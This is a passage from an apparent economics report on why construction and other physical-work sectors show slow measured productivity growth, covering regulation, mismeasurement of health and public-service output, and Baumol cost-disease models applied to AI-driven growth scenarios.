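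State growth rates ranged from about −3 to about 2 percent a year. Connecticut, Rhode Island and Vermont did worst, and West Virginia, South Carolina and Montana were among the best. Growth was lower in metropolitan areas that scored higher on the Wharton index, a survey-based measure of how strictly local governments control building. Of the index's components, delay in approving projects had the strongest link to low growth. Permit caps and developer fees were also linked to low growth.

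Construction productivity grew faster in metropolitan areas where more of the building took place far from the centre, perhaps because builders there can find room for large projects and rarely have to demolish anything. An area's size and density made no difference. The seven most useful variables together explained only 24 percent of the variation in growth between areas.

Garcia and Molloy's measure may exaggerate even that, because its count of workers includes remodellers. Where a city permits few new houses, more of its builders will work on old ones, and measured productivity will fall even if every crew works as fast as before. Their checks with narrower groups of workers gave similar results, but those groups also included remodellers.

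### Why houses are harder to repeat than cars

Potter, who trained as a structural engineer, attributes the stall mostly to the nature of the work. Efficient production depends on repetition, and building sites differ in slope, soil, shape, climate and earthquake risk. The United States also has about 20,000 permitting jurisdictions, each with its own requirements. Americans build about a million single-family homes a year, but buy around 15 million cars and 100 million smartphones.

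Building in a factory should solve much of this, but it creates new costs. The manufacturer has to make the building in pieces that fit on a lorry, strengthen them to survive the journey, and pay a crew to join them. Because the pieces are bulky, a factory can usually sell only within about a day's drive. Mobile home makers, for instance, run dozens of plants around the country, each serving a small market.

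Prefabrication has a poor record in construction. According to Goldman Sachs, it accounted for about a third of new American homes a year at its peak between 1960 and 1970, and accounts for about 5 percent now. Operation Breakthrough, a federal programme to industrialise homebuilding around 1970, failed. Katerra, which tried to run construction like a manufacturing business, failed at a cost of $2.3 billion. TBPN Digest's *Why construction productivity keeps falling* (2025), which summarises an interview with Potter, attributes Katerra's failure to one-off projects on sites that do not repeat. The long decline of prefabrication is better evidence, though, because a single bankruptcy can have many causes.

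Garcia and Molloy are more hopeful about factory-made homes. They point out that these homes need much less labour and suggest that building codes and other regulations may have kept them rare. They and Potter may both be right, because a factory can save a lot of labour while its owner spends the savings on transport, connectors and stronger frames. That would raise labour productivity without making homes much cheaper.

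Construction also stopped becoming more mechanized. Machines' share of construction costs rose from 4 percent in 1948 to 12 percent in 1968, fell to 10 percent in the 1970s, and has stayed there. Elsie Peng, who wrote the Goldman Sachs study, notes that builders already had bulldozers, cranes and concrete mixers in the 1950s. The boom may therefore have been partly a one-time gain from machines that suited building sites, with few other suitable machines invented in the decades that followed.

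Peng estimates that new technology has added 0.8 percentage points a year to construction productivity since 1965, compared with 1 to 1.3 points in other industries, and that tighter regulation has subtracted 0.7 points a year. Productivity fell by 0.6 percent a year in construction and grew by 1.6 percent in the wider economy, a gap of 2.2 points. Regulation and the smaller gains from technology together account for about half of that gap, and regulation is the larger factor of the two. The regulation estimate comes from comparing countries, which may also differ in other ways that affect productivity.

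Land-use rules and the physical nature of building overlap as explanations. The Levitts avoided the variation between sites by building on one enormous site, so rules that prevent enormous sites make that variation much more expensive. The disagreement is mostly about how much would improve if governments relaxed the rules. Potter expects the rules to matter less than the difficulty of the building process itself.

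### Countries with other rules

Most of the evidence goes against a purely American explanation. *Stagnant Construction Productivity Is a Worldwide Problem* uses databases covering dozens of countries to test whether construction did better abroad, as it should have if American rules were the main cause. A comparison by Australia's Productivity Commission, which the blog Conversable Economist reproduces, shows construction trailing the rest of the economy in several countries, with the widest gap in the United States. McKinsey's study of 38 countries found weak or negative growth in construction productivity in most of them.

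The test is not decisive, because many of these countries restrict building too. Australian firms may be small for the same reason American ones are. A better test would compare countries by how much their rules tightened. Goldman Sachs reports that the United States tightened land-use rules more than any other member of the G10, a group of rich economies, and it also has the worst record in construction. This fits the regulatory explanation, but it is only one country.

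Belgium and the Netherlands are exceptions to the general stagnation. The Dutch bank ING (2022) reports that labour productivity in construction has risen by about 20 percent in both countries since 1995, or roughly 0.7 percent a year, and links the rise to investment in industrialised building and digital tools. That rate is respectable for construction but would be slow for manufacturing. Both countries are crowded, so their builders are unlikely to have had empty land like that on Long Island in 1947.

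*Productivity Growth in Construction Value Chains* traced the industries that contribute to a finished building in 12 European countries and found that most of the productivity growth came from outside construction, which suggests that builders' suppliers did better than builders. When a factory starts making roof trusses that carpenters used to cut on site, the gain appears in manufacturing, and the builders keep the jobs that are hardest to speed up. A forecaster who looks only at the construction sector would miss some of AI's effect in the same way.

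Judging from the international record, construction probably faces the same technological difficulty in different countries, and regulation makes it worse in some of them. Regulation probably explains more of the difference between the United States and other countries than of the difference between construction and manufacturing.

### Which obstacles could AI remove?

AI could shorten some permitting delays. When a city takes six months to approve a house because two officials have a backlog, software that checks drawings against the building code could cut the wait. It will not change the minds of neighbours who oppose a hundred houses at a public hearing, and they can also use AI to write objections. Garcia and Molloy's measure of delay averages projects that comply with existing rules and projects that need exemptions, so it does not show how much of the delay is clerical. In D'Amico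 and colleagues' model, faster paperwork would leave ρ unchanged, and builders would still propose small projects.

Builders' small size may hold back AI less than it held back earlier technology. The model assumes that each builder pays for its own innovations, but an AI company can spread its costs over thousands of builders through subscriptions. Software that orders materials, schedules subcontractors and checks progress from photographs could also help one manager supervise more sites, which would mean a higher ω in the model. If ω rose from 2 to 4, a builder's fourth project would be 71 percent as productive as its first, instead of 50 percent.

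Construction has had little success borrowing from other industries, however. Peng finds that builders gained very little from advances in computing and communications over the past fifty years. Among patents granted after 2015, 5.6 percent in construction had a software component, compared with 39.7 percent in other fields. Potter adds that subcontractors rely on sparse drawings and shared habits, so a new method requires extra design work and training and can put a project far over budget. AI could make the design work cheaper, but the builder would still bear the risk of going over budget.

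Varied building sites create work for both designers and crews. An AI system could reduce the design work by adapting a standard house to a sloping plot or another county's code in minutes, but the crew would still have to dig the slope. Saving the crew's time would take machines that can handle varied sites, which depends more on robotics than on software.

The weight and cost of its materials leave construction less room for improvement than manufacturing. Potter and Syverson (2025), in *Building Costs and House Prices*, report that materials made up 57 percent of the cost of putting up a house between 2010 and 2024, and installation, which is mostly labour, made up the other 43 percent. Potter argues that factories already make lumber, concrete and drywall about as cheaply as any goods are made. If AI and robots halved installation costs while material prices stayed the same, building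 costs would fall by about 21 percent. Building costs are 60 to 70 percent of the full cost of a new house where land is plentiful, so the house would become about 14 percent cheaper.

Cheaper building would help buyers less where land is scarce or permits are hard to get. Potter and Syverson found that building costs explained only about a quarter of the variation in house prices between the 100 largest American metropolitan areas in 2024. In San Jose, new houses cost 89 percent more per square foot than would be predicted from local building costs. If a city like that keeps issuing the same number of permits, cheaper building will mostly reduce the number of builders and raise land prices. Labour productivity in construction would rise, but the city would get hardly any more homes.

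## In which other sectors is output hard to measure?

Official figures probably understate productivity growth in construction by about half a percentage point a year. The understatement is probably larger in American health care, and in parts of government the measurement method always puts productivity growth at zero. Official figures can also make a service look better than it is.

### Pricing a treatment or pricing a disease

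According to official figures, TFP in American health care and social assistance fell by 0.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2018, while it grew by 0.9 percent a year in the whole economy. Yet life expectancy at birth rose by 3.2 years between 1990 and 2017. Cutler, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Satellite Account for Health in the United States* that the productivity record could look very different if medicine caused even part of that rise and statisticians counted it.

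The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks hospitals and doctors to price the same bill year after year, such as a stay for a heart attack under a particular insurance plan. When surgeons introduce a better operation, the bureau may add it to its price index as a new item, which leaves the index unchanged, or group it with the old operation, in which case the index moves with the difference in fees. Neither method counts the extra years patients live. Hedonic regression, which the Census Bureau uses for houses, works badly here because patients seldom pay the full price or know how much a treatment will help them.

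Statistical agencies also treat hospitals, doctors and drug makers as separate industries. If a cheap pill replaces heart surgery, hospital output falls and drug makers' output rises a little, but the statistics don't show that treating heart disease has become cheaper.

*Measuring the Value of Cataract Surgery* (Shapiro, Shapiro and Wilcox, 2001) uses one operation to show why health care output is hard to measure. A cataract is a clouded lens in the eye, and around 1950 a patient often spent a week in hospital after a surgeon removed it. By 1969 the usual stay was three nights, and by 1985 most patients went home the same day. In the late 1970s American surgeons also began to insert an artificial lens, which spared patients thick glasses. The consumer price index tracked the prices of hospital services and doctors' services, weighted by past spending, but not the price of treating a cataract.

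Suppose, with invented prices, that a cataract operation once required three hospital nights at $500 each and a surgeon's fee of $1,500. It now requires no nights and the fee is the same, but the price of a hospital night has doubled. A price index with the old weights rises by 50 percent, because hospital nights made up half of the old bill, but the cost of treating a cataract has fallen by 50 percent, from $3,000 to $1,500. Measured productivity barely changes, since the hospital provides fewer nights with fewer staff.

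Even economists who try to measure a treatment's benefit can get it wrong. In Olmsted County, Minnesota, the rate of cataract surgery among people over 65 nearly quadrupled between 1980 and 1994. As the operation became easier to bear, people had it earlier, while they could still see fairly well. The immediate improvement in a typical patient's sight shrank, so an economist who measured only that would conclude the operation had become less valuable. The larger benefit comes later, because the patient avoids years of failing sight.

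*Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?* (Dunn, Hall and Dauda, 2022) estimates quality-adjusted prices for medical care as a whole by combining a price index with published studies of what new treatments cost and achieve, and with estimates of how quickly they spread. Between 2000 and 2017, official medical prices rose 0.53 percent a year relative to general inflation, or 9 percent over the period. Quality-adjusted prices fell 1.33 percent a year relative to inflation, or 20 percent over the period. The gap of almost 1.9 points a year is more than twice the largest quality bias that Garcia and Molloy found for houses.

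### What a health account adds

A satellite account is a set of statistics that economists keep alongside GDP without changing GDP itself. Cutler and colleagues built one for health that treats diseases as the industries. Using survey data on elderly Americans from 1999 to 2012, they divided spending, deaths and disability among 80 conditions. For each condition, they compared the health of people who had it with that of similar people who did not. If the gap shrank over time, they credited medical care with the improvement.

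They measured health in quality-adjusted years, in which a year of illness or disability counts for less than a year of full health. Better treatment added 1.69 such years to life after 65. The actual gain was only 1.04 years, because more people had chronic conditions, partly through obesity. Cutler and colleagues valued a healthy year at $100,000 and subtracted the $58,000 by which lifetime medical spending had risen. To get a growth rate, they divided the result by the net value of care in 1999. For this they assumed that medicine accounted for half of the 12.2 healthy years a 65-year-old could then expect, at a cost of about $80,000:

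(1.69 × 100,000 − 58,000) ÷ (6.1 × 100,000 − 80,000) ≈ 0.21

A gain of 21 percent over thirteen years is 1.5 percent a year, during a period when official figures show almost no growth. If a healthy year is worth only $50,000, the net gain is about $25,000, which Cutler and colleagues cannot distinguish from zero. The growth rate also depends heavily on the assumption that medicine accounted for half of healthy life in 1999. The same formula gives 3.1 percent a year if the share was a quarter and 1.0 percent if it was three-quarters.

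The 1.5 percent is a growth rate of the value of health minus its cost, so it is not directly comparable with official TFP. It is good evidence that the official figure is too low, but the difference can't simply be added to GDP. The estimates for particular diseases vary in quality. Cutler and colleagues credit medicine with preventing 233,000 deaths from cardiovascular disease among the elderly, close to the 219,000 in a model built on clinical trials. For bowel cancer, they find that deaths per case fell by 35 percent, compared with 8 percent in the national cancer registry.

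Most of the gain came from a few diseases. The net value of treating cardiovascular disease rose by $89,000 per patient, much of it through better control of blood pressure and cholesterol. The net value of care for arthritis, back pain and similar conditions fell by $3,000 per patient, because spending grew quickly and health hardly improved. Drugs therefore account for much of the hidden growth in American medicine, so that growth is weak evidence that nurses and care assistants now do more hands-on work per hour.

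### When output is whatever it cost

Many public services have no price, so statisticians can't calculate their output by adjusting sales for price changes. Traditionally, they assume that output equals inputs. If a government buys 5 percent more labour, equipment and supplies for its army, measured defence output rises by 5 percent, and productivity growth is zero by definition. In Britain, inputs to immigration and citizenship services grew by 20.6 percent in 2023, mainly because of demand for asylum services, so their measured output grew by the same amount. Under this method, an office that used AI to decide the same number of cases with 10 percent fewer people would appear to produce less.

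Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has replaced this convention for most public service output, measuring 61.9 percent of it directly in 2023, up from 60.0 percent in 2022. According to its methods guide, ONS counts activities such as operations, GP appointments and pupils attending school, and weights each by its cost. If hip replacements make up 80 percent of a hospital's costs and rise by 5 percent, while scans make up 20 percent and rise by 10 percent, output grows by 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percent. The cataract problem can return here, because moving a patient from an expensive overnight stay to a cheaper day visit lowers measured output unless statisticians give both the same weight.

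ONS then adjusts the output of some services for quality. For hospitals it uses survival after surgery, estimated health gains, waiting times and patients' opinions. For schools it relies mostly on exam results, and it spreads a secondary pupil's results over five years of schooling. The table shows how much the adjustment changed productivity growth in 2023. ONS does not state the unadjusted figure for courts, prisons, probation and fire services, so that figure is calculated from growth in output and inputs.

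| UK public service | Productivity growth before quality adjustment, 2023 (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Education | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Courts, prisons, probation and fire | −1.9 | −9.1 |
| All public services | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Courts heard more cases and prisons held more people in 2023, but court delays grew, released prisoners reoffended more, and assaults and self-harm in prison increased. A forecaster who looked only at the number of cases would have missed most of the decline in quality.

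Adjusting output for quality introduces other errors. The Productivity Institute, a British research body, warns that it can give a service too much credit, since exam results also depend on pupils' homes, motivation and mental health. Prisons, similarly, are not the only influence on reoffending. ONS lost much of its usual exam data during the pandemic, and it has used a test taken only in England to estimate pupils' performance in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

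Recent figures are much less certain. In November 2026, ONS estimated that health care productivity grew by 1.1 percent in 2025, with a 95 percent interval from −3.6 to 5.7 percent. The estimate made no allowance for changes in quality after 2023. ONS's estimate of growth in 2024 was 0.4 percent in February 2026. It rose to 1.1 percent by August, in *Public service productivity, quarterly, UK* (2026), mainly because statisticians had changed the deflator for services that the NHS buys from GPs, dentists and opticians, and to 1.5 percent in November. If AI raised the productivity of British health care by 1 percent in a single year, the effect would be about as large as these two revisions combined.

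Social care involves physical work, and its output is among the least well measured. ONS counts output directly for 71 percent of children's social care but only 37 percent of adult social care. In England it can count adults in residential and nursing homes, but it has no direct measure for care workers who visit people at home to help them wash, dress and eat. For 2023 it found problems in the data and went back to assuming that the quantity of adult social care in the UK had grown exactly as fast as inputs. If a lifting device let one care worker do a job that used to need two, the productivity gain would not show up in that figure, apart from any effect on quality.

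### Repairs, haircuts and clean floors

Garages, hairdressers and cleaning firms charge prices, so statisticians can estimate their output by dividing their takings by a price index for a standard job, such as a haircut or a brake repair. This method counts paid jobs but mostly misses whether they solved the customer's problem. Suppose better diagnostic software helps a mechanic find a fault on the first visit instead of the second. The customer pays for one visit instead of two, so the garage's recorded output from that repair halves. The garage's hours also fall, so its productivity looks unchanged, as in the cataract example.

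Cleaning firms often charge by the hour. If statisticians track the hourly rate, they miss gains in efficiency, as they do when they use input-cost indexes for construction. The statistics can also miss declines in quality. A salon that cuts appointments from forty minutes to twenty at the same price doubles its recorded output per hour, even if customers leave with worse haircuts.

People also do a lot of this work for themselves, and GDP excludes it. Economists have proposed a satellite account for housework too. When a household replaces a paid cleaner with a robot vacuum, recorded cleaning output falls although the floor is just as clean. When the robot replaces the householder's own sweeping, GDP includes the sale of the machine but not the hours saved. These examples show the likely direction of the errors but not their size.

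### Factories have the same trouble

Output may be hard to measure even in manufacturing, where goods can be counted. In official figures, American manufacturing TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1987 and 2009 and then fell very slightly until 2023. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) suspected that the deflators missed improvements in the goods, and checked this by comparing the prices consumers paid with the prices producers and importers reported.

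In the consumer price index, television prices fell by 15.4 percent a year between 1997 and 2023, while the deflator for the industry that makes televisions and other audio and video equipment fell by only 1.1 percent a year. Across durable goods, which include cars, machinery and electronics, producer and import prices rose 2.6 percentage points a year faster than consumer prices. One likely reason is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses hedonic regression to adjust for changes in quality in 36 of the 273 basic items in the consumer index, but in only three narrow categories in the producer index.

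The error in TFP is smaller than the gap in prices because factories also buy durable goods. If the chips and screens in a television improved more than statisticians thought, the factory used more input than they recorded, which offsets part of the missing output. Using tables of what industries buy from one another, Atalay and colleagues estimate that official figures understate TFP growth by 1.7 percentage points a year in durable goods, 0.4 points in nondurable goods and 0.8 points in all manufacturing. The largest error, 5.8 points, is in computers and electronics, but they find errors throughout manufacturing. With the correction, manufacturing TFP grew by 0.6 percent a year after 2009.

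This evidence is indirect. Atalay and colleagues accept that the consumer index could be the inaccurate one, if statisticians overstate how much electronic goods improve, but studies with detailed product data suggest the opposite. The paper's correction also cannot explain why growth slowed after 2009, because the error was slightly larger before then.

Outside manufacturing they find the opposite error, with official figures overstating TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. Hospitals and shops buy computers that are better than the statistics show, so they use more capital and materials than the statistics record. If robots improve faster than their price index shows, the same error will spread to the sectors that buy them. The small figure doesn't show that service output is measured well, because the method finds an error only when it affects one price index and not the other, and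 neither index includes a price for a cured patient. The method also can't test construction deflators, because new buildings count as investment rather than consumption.

Correcting the construction figures alone would narrow the gap with manufacturing. Correcting both sectors would leave the gap about the same, since the 0.8 points for manufacturing is slightly more than the 0.58 points Garcia and Molloy estimated for construction. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different years, and one concerns TFP and the other labour productivity. Still, anyone who tests a theory by comparing fast-growing and slow-growing sectors has to allow for errors in both.

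The table's second column is a rough judgement about what most workers in each sector do. The last column gives the likely error in measured productivity growth, with economists' estimates where they exist.

| Sector | Physical share of work | How statisticians measure output | Likely error in productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction (US) | High | Spending ÷ price indexes for buildings and inputs | Too low, by about 0.5 points a year |
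| Durable goods (US) | High, much of it by machine | Sales ÷ producer price indexes | Too low, by up to 1.7 points |
| Nondurable goods (US) | High, much of it by machine | Sales ÷ producer price indexes | Too low, by about 0.4 points |
| Health care (US) | Medium | Spending ÷ prices of separate treatments | Too low, perhaps by 1.5 points or more |
| Health care (UK) | Medium | Treatments weighted by cost, adjusted for quality | Either way |
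| Schools (UK) | Low | Pupils attending, adjusted mainly for exam results | Either way |
| Adult social care (UK) | High | Partly care-home places, otherwise equal to inputs | Pulled towards zero |
| Repair, cleaning, personal care | High | Takings ÷ prices of a standard job or hour | Often too low; too high if quality falls |
| Defence and immigration (UK) | Medium | Equal to inputs | Fixed at zero, whatever the true rate |

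## What does cost-disease theory predict when only some sectors improve?

If AI makes office work much faster but builders, nurses and cooks work no faster than before, most economists would expect physical services to become more expensive relative to everything else. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) derived this effect, known as cost disease, from a two-sector model, and forecasters still rely on the idea. The OECD, for example, subtracts a Baumol effect from its estimates of how much AI can add to growth.

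Baumol sorted activities by the role that labour plays in them. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting the hours. In teaching and live music, the labour is a large part of what people pay for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and the audience would complain if the players tried to cut that time. Baumol expected productivity in such activities to rise only sporadically. Economists now call these activities stagnant, even when they improve slowly.

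Baumol distinguishes work in which labour is only a means to the product, such as making air conditioners, from work in which labour is itself the product, such as performing a quintet. Construction is the first kind, since few people who buy a house would mind if it had taken half the hours to build, as long as it was just as good. Personal care is closer to the second, because a frail patient may value the carer's time for its own sake. Baumol's theory therefore gives a reason to expect slow productivity growth in care, but for construction it only describes what follows if growth is slow.

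### Equal wages, unequal progress

Baumol's model has one input, labour. Workers can move between the two sectors, so both sectors pay the same wage. In the stagnant sector (s), output per worker never changes. In the progressive sector (p), it grows at a rate r:

Yₛ = a × Lₛ
Yₚ = b × Lₚ × e^(rt)

Y is output, L is the number of workers, t is time in years, and a and b are output per worker at the start. Baumol assumed that wages rise as fast as productivity in the progressive sector, from W to We^(rt). The cost of a unit of output is the wage divided by output per worker:

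Cₛ = We^(rt) ÷ a
Cₚ = We^(rt) ÷ be^(rt) = W ÷ b

The progressive sector's unit cost stays the same, while the stagnant sector's rises without limit. If r is 2 percent, the stagnant sector's unit cost doubles in 35 years, even though its workers are no less efficient. The assumption about wage growth affects only the general price level, because the stagnant sector's cost relative to the progressive sector's is (b ÷ a) × e^(rt) as long as the two wages are equal.

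What happens to output depends on the buyers. If they keep spending the same share of their money on each sector, no workers move, and the stagnant sector's output stays flat while the other's grows. Baumol thought that hand-made furniture, made-to-measure clothes and haute cuisine were shrinking into small luxury trades in this way. If buyers instead want the two products in the same real proportions as before, workers have to move to the stagnant sector, because it can expand only by hiring. Its share of the workforce and the growth rate of total output are then:

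Lₛ ÷ L = Ke^(rt) ÷ (1 + Ke^(rt))
Growth rate = r ÷ (1 + Ke^(rt))

K is the initial number of workers in the stagnant sector for each worker in the progressive sector. Suppose the workforce starts evenly split, so K is 1, and r is 2 percent. Output grows by 1 percent a year at first. After fifty years the stagnant sector employs 73 percent of workers and growth has slowed to 0.54 percent. After a hundred years it employs 88 percent and growth is 0.24 percent.

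Growth slows in this economy, but the output of both sectors still rises every year. An hour's wage buys as much of the stagnant service as it did at the start, and a growing amount of everything else. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, note that the word "disease" suggests something that needs a cure, but the shift may be the efficient outcome in a healthy economy.

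People whose pay lags behind the average wage lose, because the prices of the services they buy rise faster than their income. Baumol worried that American cities would have to pay more every year for the same schools, police and hospitals. In his model, though, the cost of a fixed amount of policing rises only as fast as wages, so it takes a constant share of residents' income. That share has to grow only if the city expands its services as fast as private consumption.

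### Doubling productivity in 60 percent of the economy

Suppose AI doubles productivity in sectors that account for 60 percent of spending, while the physical sectors, the other 40 percent, do not improve. The effect on total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between the sectors' products when relative prices change.

Suppose productivity doubles in sectors that make up 60 percent of spending and doesn't change in the other 40 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between sectors is one, spending shares stay the same and output rises by about 52 percent (2^0.6 × 1^0.4 ≈ 1.52). Hulten's theorem gives the same answer if the weights stay fixed.

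If the elasticity of substitution is zero, people buy everything in fixed proportions. Suppose a bundle of goods and services takes one hour of work, 0.6 in the improving sectors and 0.4 in the physical ones. If AI doubles productivity in the improving sectors, the bundle takes 0.6 ÷ 2 + 0.4 = 0.7 hours, so output rises by 43 percent (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). The physical sectors' share of spending and employment rises from 40 to 57 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.7), so about 17 of every 100 workers have to move from offices to building sites, wards and kitchens. Even if productivity in the improving sectors became infinite, each bundle would still take 0.4 hours, so output could never exceed 2.5 times its starting level.

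For other elasticities (σ), if AI multiplies productivity in the improving sectors by A, output is multiplied by:

(0.6 × A^(σ−1) + 0.4)^(1 ÷ (σ−1))

| Elasticity | Rise in output if productivity doubles (%) | Physical share of spending afterwards (%) | Highest possible output, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 57 | 2.5 |
| 0.27 | 45 | 53 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 49 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 52 | 40 | No limit |
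| 2 | 60 | 25 | No limit |

If AI doubles productivity in the sectors it improves, the choice of elasticity matters fairly little, since any value from zero to one gives a gain of between 43 and 52 percent. If productivity far more than doubles, the elasticity largely determines the result. The same arithmetic applies to tasks within a firm.

The 40 percent is also an assumption. Construction, health and social care, accommodation and food, and other services make up about 17 percent of American GDP. If productivity stayed the same in those four sectors and doubled everywhere else, output would rise by 71 percent with fixed proportions and by 78 percent with an elasticity of substitution of one. With fixed proportions, output could never exceed 5.9 times its starting level, however much the other sectors improved. But the doubling scenario assumes that AI also doubles productivity in farming,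 mining, manufacturing and transport, which involve plenty of physical work.

### What happened in American industries

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the theory on data for 67 American industries from 1948 to 2001. As Baumol predicted, industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices and falling relative output. Their share of the economy also grew, which slowed productivity growth overall.

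Errors in deflators could produce much of this pattern. If a price index overstates an industry's inflation, it also understates the industry's productivity growth, so the industry appears to have cost disease even if it doesn't. Nordhaus identified this as the main statistical concern and also ran the tests on 28 industry groups with relatively well-measured output. That reduces the risk of a false result, but it leaves out the hard-to-measure sectors where forecasters most need an answer.

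Duernecker and colleagues measured the slowdown more directly, using data on 63 industries. They calculated how fast American productivity would have grown from 1949 to 2019 if each industry had kept its share of the economy from around 1950. Total factor productivity (TFP) would have grown 0.81 percent a year instead of 0.57 percent, and would have been 18 percent higher by 2019. Labour productivity would have grown 1.67 percent a year instead of 1.51 percent. The loss of TFP growth was largest in the 1980s, at 0.48 percentage points a year, and had fallen to 0.13 points by the 2010s.

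Triplett and Bosworth (2003), in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, concluded that cost disease had been cured. They found that labour productivity in 27 American service industries grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year between 1995 and 2000, almost the same as the 2.6 percent for the economy as a whole. In the 22 industries with longer records, it had grown by only 1.0 percent a year from 1977 to 1995.

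Services were at best partly cured of cost disease. The evidence covers only five years, and excluding the booming brokerage industry lowers average productivity growth in services to 1.9 percent. Triplett and Bosworth also left out social services because of data problems. Even when services speed up on average, workers and spending can keep moving towards the slowest of them. In Duernecker and colleagues' figures, such shifts reduced labour productivity growth by 0.48 percentage points a year in the 1990s, more than in any other decade.

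Part of the improvement also came from better statistics. Recorded labour productivity in medical care fell by 0.5 percent a year before 1995 and rose by 0.7 percent a year afterwards. Triplett and Bosworth attribute the change to new price indexes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced from 1992. These rose more slowly than the old ones, so recorded productivity could have improved even if hospitals had not changed. In mental health care, replacing the old indexes with better ones turned a recorded fall in output of 1.4 percent a year between 1990 and 1995 into a rise of 5.0 percent.

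Baumol was right to list hospitals among the stagnant activities, at least in the official figures, but he also listed retailing, where productivity went on to grow about as fast as in goods production. The table gives labour productivity growth since 1947 for some of the industries in Duernecker and colleagues' data. The second column is a rough judgement.

| US service industry | Mostly physical work? | Labour productivity growth a year (%) |
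|---|---|---|
| Waste management | Yes | 2.5 |
| Rail transport | Yes | 2.3 |
| Retail trade | Partly | 2.1 |
| Trucking | Yes | 2.0 |
| Education | No | 0.7 |
| Legal services | No | 0.4 |
| Hospitals and nursing homes | Partly | 0.1 |
| Restaurants and bars | Yes | −0.5 |
| Other services, including repair | Yes | −0.6 |

Physical industries appear at both ends of the table, and lawyers and teachers are close to the bottom. AI may speed up legal work and teaching long before it speeds up waste collection. Forecasters could therefore be wrong to assume that AI will leave behind the same industries that stagnated in the past.

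### Less suitable workers, or a hidden benefit

Young (2013), in *Structural transformation, the mismeasurement of productivity growth and the cost disease*, argues that the gap in productivity growth between goods and services partly reflects who works in them. People tend to choose the work they are best at. As services expand, they recruit people who are less suited to them, which slows growth in output per worker. Manufacturing keeps its best workers as it shrinks, so its average output per worker rises.

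Young estimated the size of this effect from changes in defence spending, which move workers between sectors for reasons that have little to do with productivity. By conventional estimates, productivity grows 0.8 percentage points a year faster in goods than in services in the United States, and 1.4 points faster across the OECD countries. After Young's correction, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.5 points faster in goods to 0.4 points faster in services.

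This matters for AI because the fixed-proportions example moves so many people into physical work. Suppose the people who move are only 80 percent as productive as those already doing the work. Output then rises by about 38 percent instead of 43 percent, and output per worker in the physical sectors falls by about 6 percent, even though the original builders and nurses are as productive as before.

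The evidence on earnings is less favourable to Young. In *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services*, Shu reports that Americans who moved out of manufacturing earned less than existing staff in education, health and public services, as Young's argument implies, but more than existing staff in professional services. Shu concludes that selection explains little of the cost disease overall. The health result still suggests that an influx of former office workers could make care look less productive for a time.

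Oulton (1999), in the Bank of England paper *Must the growth rate decline?*, points out that Baumol's slowdown follows only if stagnant sectors sell to final buyers. Suppose productivity grows by 2 percent a year in car making and 1 percent a year in hairdressing, which sells to final buyers. If hairdressing takes 20 percent of spending, overall growth is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 percent. If its share rises to 40 percent, overall growth falls to 1.6 percent.

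Now suppose the other industry provides business services to the car makers. Consumers buy only cars, and improvements in business services make cars cheaper to produce, in addition to the car makers' own productivity gains. If business services account for 20 percent of the cost of a car, growth is 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 percent. If their share grows to 40 percent, growth rises to 2.4 percent, so a shift towards the slower industry now raises growth.

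In the United Kingdom, the Domar weight of financial and business services rose from 0.084 in 1979 to 0.198 in 1995. Oulton estimated that this added about 0.08 percentage points a year to TFP growth, even though the sector's productivity grew more slowly than that of manufacturing.

The physical sectors benefit much less from this exception. In Oulton's figures for 1995, financial and business services sold almost two-thirds of their output to other British sectors, while miscellaneous personal services sold less than a tenth. Construction sold only about a seventh, because the national accounts treat a new building as a final product even when a firm buys it. That share understates construction's role in supplying capital to other firms, but haircuts and home care make no similar uncounted contribution.

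### How readily do buyers switch?

Duernecker and colleagues fitted a model to the American economy from 1947 to 2019, divided into goods, progressive services and stagnant services. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.27 between goods and services, so buyers hardly replace one with the other, and 1.03 between progressive and stagnant services. Household spending surveys from 1999 to 2015 also indicated that the two kinds of service are substitutes.

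Stagnant services need not come to dominate the economy if people buy less of them as their prices rise. Duernecker and colleagues ran their model forward, assuming that productivity in each of its three sectors keeps growing at its 1999–2019 average rate. Aggregate labour productivity growth slows only from 0.81 percent a year in 2019–2039 to 0.74 percent in 2069–2089. If productivity in stagnant services stops growing, aggregate productivity growth slows from 0.73 to 0.65 percent.

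The estimate of 1.03 is so close to one that a model with an elasticity of exactly one fits the aggregate data almost as well. Neither figure is quite what a forecaster of AI needs, which is the elasticity between the work AI speeds up and the physical work it leaves alone. Estimating that would require a different grouping of industries, because this model puts construction in the goods sector, and its stagnant services include law, education and computer systems design, all of which AI may speed up.

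Construction's history is consistent with an elasticity of about one. By Goolsbee and Syverson's figures, the price of construction relative to everything else has risen to about 2.7 times its 1970 level, while construction's share of GDP has stayed close to 4.3 percent. If Americans had kept buying buildings in fixed proportion to everything else, that share would have reached almost 11 percent. Even if one percentage point a year of the recorded price rise reflected better quality, the share would still have reached about 7 percent.

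However, people may have bought less construction for reasons other than price, and local rules stopped some of them from buying as much as they wanted. Where a planning board limits new homes, the quantity built reflects permits more than how readily buyers switch. A forecaster who treats the historical figure for switching as a fixed preference could be wrong about a period when rules or incomes change quickly.

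### When the stagnation is a measurement error

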